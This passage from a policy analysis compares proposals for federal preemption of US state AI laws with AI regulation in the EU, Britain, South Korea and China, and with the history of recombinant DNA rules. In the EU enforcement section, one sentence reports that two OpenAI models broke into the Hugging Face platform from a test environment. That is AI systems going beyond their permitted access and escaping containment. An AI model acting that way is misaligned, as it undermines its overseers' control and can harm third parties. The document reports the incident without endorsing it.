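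The FRONTIER Act would also limit a frontier regulator's power to police uses. Commerce Department officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, so they could not extend the law to ordinary businesses. An emergency order could restrict a model for "particular purposes or uses", but only if those uses presented an imminent catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so a biased grading tool would not qualify.

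### Three state laws under three proposals

The table shows how the House's 2025 moratorium, the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would each affect California's frontier law, Colorado's act on automated decisions and California's 2026 law on children and companion chatbots.

| State law | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Blocked | Mostly blocked | Framework, model reports and incident reports probably blocked; whistleblower protection survives |
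| Colorado SB 26-189 | Blocked | Employers' duties survive; developers' duties probably do | Survives |
| California SB 1119 | Blocked | Age checks and time limits survive; risk assessments before release are doubtful | Survives |

Under the June draft, SB 53's duties to manage risk before release are clearly about development. Its duty to report incidents after release is harder to classify, because the draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment. A court might keep that duty or strike it along with the rest. The FRONTIER Act removes this uncertainty by explicitly naming incident reports. It has no section on whistleblowers, so California's protection for them would remain.

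All of an employer's duties under Colorado's act apply after deployment. A vendor might argue that its duty to document a hiring tool for customers regulates how it builds the tool. Colorado could reply that the duty arises from selling the tool, and the June draft leaves regulation of how companies distribute and offer AI to the states. The FRONTIER Act is less likely to displace the documentation duty, because that duty has nothing to do with catastrophes.

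SB 1119 is the hardest case under the June draft. Its default time limit governs a product already on the market, but its risk assessment may lead a company to retrain its chatbot before release, and an outside auditor may want to see how the company tested the model. The company could challenge the assessment and audit requirements without challenging the rest of the law. The FRONTIER Act's exception for laws protecting minors would preserve SB 1119.

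### Where state legislators would turn

If Congress bars states from regulating frontier safety, a state senator who wants to pass an AI bill can still write one on chatbots, workplaces or insurance. This resembles the vacuum argument, except that Congress, rather than a governor, blocks the frontier bill. Safety advocates would also no longer have their own frontier bills to work on in the states. Some would move their work to Washington, and others might help unions and parents' groups with bills on uses, forming the alliance that Ball hoped they would refuse.

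A federal frontier law would probably redirect few state bills towards uses, because only three states have frontier laws and most state AI laws already concern uses. It might also reduce demand for more regulation, since voters are more likely to notice an act of Congress than a California reporting law. But nobody would count a bare ban on state laws as regulation, so the push towards rules on uses should be stronger after a moratorium on state laws about AI development than after a federal frontier standard that imposes real duties.

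Preemption could also change how legislators write rules on uses. Suppose a state wants someone to test hiring software for bias before employers rely on it. The vendor is the sensible choice because it can test once for all its customers. But under the June draft, a duty on the vendor to test before release could be challenged, so a careful drafter would forbid employers to use software without test results. A large employer could demand these from its vendor. The Denver company with a general-purpose chatbot probably couldn't, and would have to pay for its own test or stop using the tool. Preemption would then have shifted the duty from a few developers to thousands of employers, who would pay more to meet it.

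Critics of broad rules on AI uses could welcome a ban on state development laws and still end up with worse use rules. The FRONTIER Act carries less of this risk because it leaves vendors' duties on bias outside the three preempted areas. However, its savings clause protects rules on use and deployment "provided that no substantive obligations are imposed on developers" regarding how they build, train, evaluate or release a model. Legally, that condition only limits an exception and bans nothing by itself, but it might still encourage cautious legislators to leave developers out of their bills.

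### A federal standard in exchange for limits on the states

Obernolte and Trahan proposed binding federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for states giving up some of their own rules. They argued that AI risks cross state lines and that people's protection should not depend on where they live. A federal law would cover residents of all 50 states, including those whose legislatures have no interest in frontier models.

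Fu and Phillips-Robins made the economic case for federal rules on model development. A few companies build large models at enormous cost and sell much the same product everywhere, so one set of rules saves money and little depends on local conditions. The federal government also knows more than a state can about biological and nuclear weapons. Neither point applies well to hiring, housing or insurance, where states have long experience as regulators and local markets differ.

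CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the frontier bills that became law were the modest ones, close to what the industry already does, and suggests them as a blueprint for a federal act that preempts state law. The federal bills would add provisions that no state has, such as licensed auditors and, in the FRONTIER Act, the power to suspend a model.

The main objection is that a weak standard can work as a moratorium. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft turned the states' floor into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The June draft's frontier duties dealt with catastrophic risk, but its preemption covered the development of every AI model for any purpose. On subjects such as training data, it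 would have blocked state laws for three years with no equivalent federal rule for either frontier or small developers.

The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to passing Steinhauser's test because its three preempted areas roughly match its duties. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI, had worried about the June draft but praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to a second release archived by Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge also endorsed the bill.

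A bill whose duties match its preemption when it passes can still become outdated. A federal ceiling would stop states from building on one another's disclosure and audit rules, as New York and Illinois did, and Congress rarely updates a statute that quickly. The June draft partly addressed this by ending its preemption after three years. But its disclosure and audit duties would have lapsed then too, so if Congress did nothing, developers would have had no federal standard until the states acted again. The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, though officials could choose to update the minimum contents of safety frameworks every year.

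Supporters of use-based rules have another reason to be suspicious. The trade as Obernolte and Trahan wrote it gives employers, insurers and hospitals almost nothing, so their lobbyists have good reason to ask for more. If negotiators preempted state rules on hiring and lending without writing federal ones, they would be combining the 2025 moratorium with a frontier law. Applicant 140 would lose her notice and human review in exchange for a safety framework that OpenAI already publishes for California.

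### When Congress has preempted before

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has usually preempted state technology laws only when it supplied a federal rule. It has rarely taken over an entire policy area. Major preemption laws have tended to pass with votes from both parties, after conflicting state laws had begun to multiply but before they became entrenched. By then the industry feared additional state requirements more than a single federal one. Laws on car emissions followed this pattern in the 1960s, as did laws on food labels two decades later.

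In the late 1980s, many states were considering nutrition-labeling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to override them. State leaders feared that the federal rules would be weak and unenforced. Congress responded with tough rules that states could enforce but not change, and the first Bush administration then dropped its doubts about preemption. Both 2026 House bills adopt part of that arrangement by letting state attorneys general sue developers that break the federal rules.

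The same trade went badly for people who wanted genetically modified food regulated. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed an act that barred such laws and set a far weaker federal standard. No other state had a labeling requirement in force, but about half had bills or ballot measures pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that experts broadly agreed modified food posed no extra risk, so Congress was replacing a rule that many thought misguided. There is no such agreement about companion chatbots or hiring software.

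In September 2025, before any state had a frontier law, Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that neither conflicting state laws nor a single extreme state yet justified broad preemption. The three frontier laws passed since then are so alike that a developer can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty. Colorado, their candidate for an extreme state, has since repealed its most demanding rules, which weakens the case for overriding state rules on uses. The case for overriding state frontier-model rules may soon be stronger, because California is considering rules like SB 27 that no other state has.

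A federal regulator is not always more lenient than state regulators. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics blame both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration for slowing innovation, although each gives its industry a uniform set of rules. A developer might regret replacing three state reporting laws with a federal office that has the power to halt its models.

### The proposals after the midterms

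None of the proposals has become law. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Effect on state rules on uses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Would have blocked them for ten years | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure, but no preemption by itself | Signed |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Recommendations only | Not binding |
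| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Mostly left alone | Draft; its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Almost all left alone | Not enacted |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Unknown | No text published by mid-September |

DLA Piper reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours, despite Trahan's sponsorship. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labor. The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the draft's successor was still with the House committees in September. The bill will expire with the current Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

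The Senate talks could produce a bill that puts stricter duties on developers and overrides more state law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care against catastrophic risks and a government power to block the release of unsafe models. Their bill would also override state AI laws. Until they publish a text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether it would override only frontier-model laws like SB 53 or also laws on AI uses like Colorado's. The broader override would free businesses that use AI, as well as frontier developers, from state rules.

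Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. Democratic leaders who rejected even the June draft are unlikely to accept a ban on state rules about hiring or chatbots, and would probably prefer a federal minimum that states could exceed. But President Trump can veto what they pass, and he has asked for preemption since 2025. A federal frontier law will therefore need a bargain between the parties, and the White House could demand that it also preempt the state rules on uses that the FRONTIER Act left alone.

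## What happened in the European Union, Britain, South Korea and China?

The European Union (EU) regulated AI in the opposite order to California. The first draft of its AI Act covered uses, and lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The EU case therefore can't show whether passing a frontier law first prevents broader regulation. It does provide evidence on whether work on model rules led to weaker protection from police surveillance in 2023, and whether having model rules made it easier to postpone the rules on uses in 2026.

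### A law on uses and a model with no particular use

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes the proposal as a set of prohibitions and duties graded by risk, with checks adapted from EU product safety law. Before selling a "high-risk" system, a company would have to show that the system met certain requirements, as lift makers do for their lifts. Whether a system was high-risk depended mostly on its intended purpose. For example, the category included software for sorting job applicants but not software for recommending films.

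This approach works for a program built for one job, but not for a general-purpose model. Suppose a startup in Lyon builds a résumé screener on a language model rented from an American developer. Because the startup intends the product for hiring, it would have to show that the training data were suitable and that it had checked them for bias, even though it has never seen most of them. The developer has seen the data, but it would have no duties because it did not intend the model for hiring or any other listed use. Every other company that built on the model would be in the same position as the startup, and none of them could fix a fault in the model itself.

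*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains the addition of general-purpose AI to the Act as an attempt to regulate the whole value chain, from the model to the finished product.

National governments started work on this addition before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, although many accounts date the addition to that release. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that they discussed a French draft on general-purpose systems on May 17, 2022. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that the Council, which represents those governments, adopted its position on December 6, 2022, with a new title on AI that can serve many purposes. Officials are very unlikely to have written that title in the six days after ChatGPT's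 release. It would have applied adapted versions of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone might use for a high-risk purpose, so it still regulated uses but extended the rules to companies further up the supply chain.

ChatGPT changed the form of the rules more than the decision to have them. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for developers of "foundation models" that applied regardless of how customers used the models. The final Act also has heavier duties for the most capable models, because they could cause large-scale harm through uses that nobody had listed. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) calls the result a "parallel governance track".

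The European Union first drafted its law to regulate uses of AI, then extended it to models because the original version would have given duties to companies that could not carry them out. Ball had predicted a drift in the opposite direction, from models to uses.

### Three governments object

The dispute over rules for models nearly kept the AI Act from passing. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed stricter duties for "high-impact" models. Bareis (2023) recounts that Germany, France and Italy refused to accept them at a negotiating session on November 10, 2023. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the Act at most a 10 percent chance of passing.

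France and Germany argued that the rules would hurt European companies such as the French startup Mistral. In a joint paper with Italy, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails. A government body could check the cards, but developers would face no penalties at first. The three governments said the risks came from applications of AI, not the technology itself.

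American opponents of frontier laws make much the same argument, but it was weaker in Europe. The bill already included a rule on hiring software, and the Lyon startup could not fully comply with it unless the developer cooperated. A model card would help only if it were accurate and complete, and under the joint paper a developer that published a poor one would initially have faced no penalty.

Negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The startup can now expect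 the developer to explain the model's abilities and limits, but it remains responsible for the hiring tool.

### Did the fight over models weaken limits on police surveillance?

Live facial recognition was the most disputed use in the Act. In June 2023, Parliament voted to ban it completely in public places. Biometric Update reported that the final deal allows police to use it, within limits of time and place, to look for victims of abduction or trafficking, prevent terrorism and find people suspected of serious crimes. Police may also search recorded video for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. The deal bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. In European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, the digital rights group EDRi objects that this ban leaves out the most harmful uses, in policing and at borders.

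If the diversion argument is right, the weeks spent on foundation models should help to explain these concessions. *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn't Forget Critical Provisions, As Foundation Models Overshadow Debate*, a post on a technology trade association's blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, complained at the time that recent negotiations had "almost exclusively focussed" on foundation models and had left little time for the prohibitions and the list of high-risk uses. But the association wanted that time in order to narrow the bans, so more hours of debate would not necessarily have produced more protection.

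The order of events also counts against diversion. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that the Commission's 2021 proposal already contained police exceptions but no duties for models. IAPP reported that police biometrics had been a major obstacle before the November breakdown, with governments asking for more exceptions.

Police surveillance took up more of the final talks than foundation models did. The last negotiating session began on the afternoon of December 6, 2023. By early the next morning, negotiators had agreed provisional terms for models, according to a second IAPP report. They continued until after 1:30 p.m. and broke off with prohibited police practices as the main unresolved issue, Eunews (2023) reported. They returned to it on December 8.

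Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published a text that the Council put forward during these talks. It would have allowed systems that sort people by race, religion or political opinion if the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. It would also have allowed searches of recorded video without a judge's approval. Parliament seems to have defeated the first proposal and won limits on the second, and the deal contained more prohibitions than the Commission had proposed. Amnesty International's *Open letter to EU AI Act negotiators* (2023) blamed "governments and security industry lobbyists" for the pressure to give way. Governments wanted these powers for their police and would have wanted them even if foundation models had not been under discussion.

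A trade between model rules and police uses is harder to rule out. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told IAPP that foundation models, police uses and the division of enforcement powers were "interlinked" and needed solving in parallel. Parliament may have accepted an exception for police in return for binding duties on models. The talks were private, and none of the published accounts describes such an exchange. If Parliament did make that trade, Europeans lost some protection because of the model rules, through bargaining rather than lack of attention.

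### Model duties on time, high-risk duties late

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the Commission proposed in November 2025, changed the dates for high-risk uses. Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

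The dates below come from the European Union's adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of the models | Companies that sell the systems, and the employers, banks and agencies that use them |
| Original start | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026, for listed uses such as hiring; August 2, 2027, for AI in regulated products |
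| Current start | Unchanged | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028 |
| Main enforcer | The Commission's AI Office, since August 2, 2026 | Mostly national authorities |
| Technical guidance | A code of practice; the Commission has requested no standards | One standard published in October 2026, the rest in development |

Suppose the applicant ranked 140th had applied for a job in Munich. The AI Act treats software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. From December 2027, an employer using such software must inform applicants, and rejected applicants can ask it to explain the software's part in the decision. An employer that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for this purpose may take on the duties of a manufacturer. If Colorado's act starts on schedule in January 2027, applicants in Denver will have a right to notice 11 months before applicants in Munich get one under the AI Act.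 Until December 2027, the Munich applicant has to rely on discrimination law and the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions that software makes alone.

For some products the delay could last much longer than 16 months. The Omnibus confirms that a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could sell it for years without complying. Software companies revise their products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor.

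Enforcement against model developers has begun. The Commission can evaluate their models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, incidents at AI laboratories had become the first test of how the rules are enforced, according to Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

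National authorities are much further behind. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025. The AI Office is better prepared, but the article quotes a complaint about it from Brando Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator in 2023. OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment, and Benifei objected that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

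### Why lawmakers delayed the rules on uses

A supporter of the shield argument could say that the model rules made the delay politically easy. Members of the European Parliament who voted to postpone protections for job applicants could have told voters that tough powers over OpenAI and Google were about to begin, since those powers started the week after the Omnibus took effect.

The adopted text gives other reasons: late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which together threatened to make compliance much more expensive than lawmakers had expected. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means. European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The European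 Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) originally tied the starting date to the arrival of standards and other support, with a fixed date only as a fallback, which suggests that the shortage was more than a pretext.

Still, missing standards can't be the whole explanation, because the model rules have none either. For those, the Commission instead published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply. It might have produced something similar for hiring software. But a code for a few large developers is much easier to write than requirements for border control, exams, credit scoring and medical devices, and the Commission would still have needed national authorities to enforce them.

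Worries about competitiveness created the political will for the delay. The Omnibus repeatedly mentions competitiveness and burdens on small firms. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission proposed delaying only the rules for high-risk uses. It would probably have postponed both if it had cared only about industry's complaints. The rules for models bind a few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers.

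The Omnibus negotiators also argued about products rather than models. According to Mondaq, they missed their April 2026 target for a deal because they disagreed over which product safety laws the Act should work alongside. They resolved the dispute partly by moving AI in machinery to the separate law on machines.

To balance the delay with something stricter, lawmakers added another rule on uses. The Omnibus bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse, as well as systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. Parliament announced both the ban and the postponement in the headline of its press release. Governor Newsom did something similar in California when he vetoed one chatbot bill and pointed to another that he had signed. In both places, politicians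 who delayed or rejected protections against some everyday harms offered the public protection against another.

Late standards, unprepared authorities and pressure from industry are enough to explain the delay. The model rules may have made some legislators more comfortable voting for the delay, but no public evidence shows this, and people who want less regulation of uses weren't satisfied. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that, with the Omnibus, Brussels only "bought (itself) more time". Legislators have postponed the broad duties, but most remain law.

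The Omnibus is better evidence for drift. It gives the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from its corporate group. If OpenAI sold schools an AI tutor like the one Ball imagined in 2024, and the tutor graded pupils, the grading would be a high-risk use. From December 2027, the AI Office would probably supervise the tutor as well as OpenAI's models. If a small company built the same tutor on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise it instead.

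This is close to what Ball feared, a model regulator with a say over teaching software. The rules on grading software come from the original part of the Act, and lawmakers mainly changed who enforces them, so the AI Office did not get this role by stretching a law on catastrophes. A state like New York could give its frontier office such a role only if it passed rules on educational software first or in the same bill.

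### Britain's missing frontier bill

Britain has promised a law like SB 53 but still doesn't have one. In 2023, the Conservative government decided to leave AI to existing regulators and proposed no general AI statute. The regulators would apply five broad principles, such as fairness and transparency, within their own fields. For example, the financial regulator would look at AI in lending, and the medicines regulator would look at diagnostic software.

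Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but named no bill. Newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Ministers later considered a wider bill that would also cover copyright, but that was delayed too.

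Britain has had a popular promise of narrow frontier regulation, but no frontier law, for more than two years. If the vacuum argument is right, support for broad rules on uses should grow in such a country, but Parliament has not passed any. It instead loosened existing rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies make significant decisions by software alone in more circumstances, provided that they tell people, let them challenge the result and offer human review. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is a broad proposal that would create a new AI authority, but he first introduced it in November 2023, before Labour promised a frontier bill, and the government has never supported it.

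Throughout this period, Britain's Parliament has passed or considered narrower rules on particular uses of AI. It passed a detailed law on self-driving vehicles in May 2024, and in February 2025 the government introduced a bill that would make it a crime to possess AI tools designed to create images of child abuse. Both measures had little to do with the regulation of frontier models.

Britain, like California after the SB 1047 veto, is a weak test because supporters of the frontier bill had reason to wait. Ministers had delayed it but not abandoned it. Britain also has more general law to fall back on than most American states. If a London employer rejected applicant 140 without any meaningful human involvement, she could demand human review under data protection law, which covers decisions by software regardless of the model used. A government under pressure to protect her can point to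 that law, whereas an American governor often has no similar law to cite.

### South Korea's combined act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. The act promotes and regulates the AI industry, and covers both AI uses and large models.

The main category in South Korea's AI act is "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for health care, energy, hiring and loans. Companies that offer such systems must manage the risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and be able to explain results as far as technically possible. Companies that offer generative AI must label what it produces. Separate safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet other tests of capability and impact. Their developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and prepare for safety incidents.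 When the act took effect, officials said that no existing model met all the tests.

The act is broad but lenient. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Its duties fall mostly on companies that supply AI products and services. A Seoul employer that bought a program to rank applicants would probably count as a "user" with few duties, as civil-society groups have complained. Applicant 140 would have to rely on the data protection law, which since March 2024 has let people ask for an explanation of fully automated decisions.

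In South Korea, as in the EU, the rules on uses came first. In February 2023, a committee of the previous National Assembly approved a bill that singled out high-risk uses, under the principle of allowing AI first and regulating it afterwards. That bill expired in 2024, and the compute-based duties appeared only in the later version. The Assembly passed the two sets of rules together, so neither can have held back the other.

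South Korea shows that legislators can regulate both frontier models and AI uses, but combining the two in one law may have kept both sets of rules weak. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into an act that had to satisfy companies, ministries and both main parties. That act requires much less of frontier developers than SB 53 does, and much less of employers than Colorado's act does.

### China's rules, one service at a time

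China regulates AI mainly through short rules on particular services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees online censorship, leads this work and can issue each rule without a vote in the legislature.

- Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They let people turn off personalized recommendations, forbid unfair price differences between customers, and require delivery platforms to protect drivers' pay and rest.
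- Rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, followed in January 2023.
- Rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, after ChatGPT prompted Chinese companies to launch rivals.
- Rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and in December 2025 the regulator published a draft on chatbots that imitate human companions.

China has no statute like SB 53. Its generative AI rules regulate models through the services that offer them. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must use lawfully obtained training data and take steps to improve the data's quality. The final version of the rules exempts companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. It would therefore not cover a powerful model that a developer kept for internal research, although such a model might pose some of the catastrophic risks that concern American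 legislators. Voluntary national guidance from 2025 does discuss weapons and loss of control.

Each Chinese rule made the next one easier. The 2022 rules created a registry in which companies file details of algorithms that can influence public opinion. The later rules on deep synthesis and generative AI both require companies to use that registry, so the regulator did not have to invent a new procedure each time. California's new auditing framework could help later legislators in a similar way.

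China's narrow AI rules have not led to a broad statute. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. That fits the idea that narrow rules can take the place of a broad law, but slower growth and competition with the United States also gave officials reasons to wait. China's narrow rules governed uses of AI, so they do not support the claim that a frontier-model law would take the place of a broad one.

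### Borrowed rules and home-grown ones

The table shows the order of events in the four cases. The last column lists only links that appear in the laws or in accounts of how officials made them.

| | What came first | What followed | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Rules on uses, proposed in 2021 | Duties for general-purpose models, which started first; later, a delay for high-risk uses | Lawmakers added model duties to fill a gap in the rules on uses. None between model duties and the delay |
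| Britain | Existing regulators and laws on particular uses | A promised frontier bill, still not law | None |
| South Korea | A 2023 bill on high-risk uses | One act covering uses and high-compute systems | The same act contains both |
| China | Rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 | Rules on deepfakes, generative AI and labeling | Later rules use the registry that the first one created |

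A law may resemble or follow an earlier one without being a result of pressure from it. The legislature may have copied another country. Copying tends to leave foreign terms or numbers that nothing in the country's own law explains, while pressure from an earlier domestic law leaves amendments, cross-references or complaints that the earlier law missed something.

By that test, the EU's model duties originated mostly within the EU. Officials were discussing the gap in May 2022, when there was no foreign frontier law to copy. But the EU may have borrowed the compute threshold from President Biden's October 2023 order, which came several weeks before the EU's final negotiations. Benifei said at an IAPP conference in mid-November that the EU was paying attention to the American order and to Britain's safety summit.

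South Korea's act looks more like a borrowed design. It divides AI by risk as the EU does, although its legislators began drafting before the EU had finished. Its threshold of 10^26 is the American figure rather than the EU's 10^25. China's later rules are the clearest example of domestic expansion, since each refers to the one before it. In Britain, foreign influence worked against legislation, since ministers reportedly delayed their frontier bill to avoid a clash with Washington.

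The drift and shield arguments both concern how a law affects later lawmaking in the same place. If Illinois copies California's frontier law, or Colorado takes the idea of high-risk systems from Brussels, that is little evidence of how the original law affected later lawmaking where it was passed. China's registry and the EU's model duties are better evidence that one AI law can lead to another, but in both cases the earlier law was about uses. Britain is the only one of the four that might still pass a standalone frontier law. If it does, its later decisions on hiring, lending and policing will show whether such a law changes anything in a country that already has general rules on automated decisions.

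## Did narrow early rules hold off broader ones for earlier technologies?

Frontier-model laws are too new to show what happens to a narrow rule over ten or twenty years, but rules for older technologies have longer records. In the United States, narrow arrangements for recombinant DNA research and genetically modified crops lasted for decades without a broad statute. Two other narrow rules did not last. Congress replaced mild national limits on car exhaust within five years of authorizing them, and California's voters expanded the state's 2018 privacy act after little more than two years. In any of these cases, the narrow rule may have had little effect on what followed, so evidence of a causal link matters more than the outcome.

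### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered bacterium could escape and cause an epidemic, particularly because the experiments often used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Biologists paused certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to agree on conditions for resuming them. They decided to match the precautions to the presumed risk of each experiment. The meeting did not calm the public, and Time's *Doomsday* reported that it set off a wave of alarming headlines.

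The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of containment. The lowest level required no special facilities, while the highest required an isolated laboratory with negative air pressure. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), the first version bound only NIH-supported research. Other federal agencies soon imposed the guidelines on the researchers they funded, but a company spending its own money could legally ignore them.

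Fredrickson, the NIH's director, hoped the guidelines for recombinant DNA research would prevent stricter local rules. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that critics in several communities were threatening to regulate or ban the research unless federal standards came quickly. So he issued the guidelines before completing an environmental review, although he knew someone might sue him for it.

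Despite the NIH guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium that summer and later extended it by four months, according to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*. A board of citizens studied the question and recommended letting the work go ahead under the guidelines. In February 1977 the council agreed and passed an ordinance that Time described as only slightly stricter than the guidelines. The guidelines didn't prevent a local law, but they gave the council a text to adopt and probably kept its law mild.

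By then a much broader federal law seemed certain. *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977), an article in the Environmental Law Reporter, predicted that one would take final shape "very soon". Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, recalls that people were debating what the law would contain, not whether it would pass. The main bills covered industry as well as universities and would have required federal licenses and inspections for laboratories. One pair of bills would have made laboratories pay for any injury they caused, even if not at fault. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that Senator Edward Kennedy's version included an 11-member national commission with six members who were not biologists.

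Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills, by Fredrickson's count, but none reached the floor of either chamber. Several things went wrong for them at once:

- New evidence persuaded some of the scientists who had raised the alarm that they had exaggerated the danger. In June 1977, 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.
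- Harvard lobbied hard for a federal law that would override rules like Cambridge's, while Kennedy wanted to let communities be stricter.
- Members of Congress proposed so many procedural amendments that the bills may have stopped through "sheer inertia", in the words of the House aide Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*.
- The chairs of the House committee and subcommittee that handled the legislation disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

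The guidelines probably helped defeat the bills too. Zimmerman wrote that nobody had ever proposed a safety standard other than the NIH's, so a federal law would mainly have extended that standard to industry. Most companies decided to follow it without a law. Johnson calls their compliance voluntary, whereas the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* credits the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies with compelling it. Either way, a new law would have changed less as more companies complied.

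But the bills came after the guidelines, and their supporters cited the exemption for industry as a reason to legislate. So the narrow rule may at first have increased demand for a broad one by making the gap obvious. Fredrickson is also not a neutral witness, since he ran the arrangement that the bills would have replaced. Still, his account establishes that an official issued a narrow rule partly to forestall broader ones, and that most of the broader ones never came.

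The NIH then loosened the guidelines repeatedly. In 1981 it exempted research using a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that had been the host in about 80 percent of studies. But its advisory committee, set up to keep bacteria inside laboratories, also began to oversee human gene therapy. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without authorization. According to Cook-Deegan, the scandal led the committee to start reviewing gene therapy proposals, and it had considered 149 by the end of 1996.

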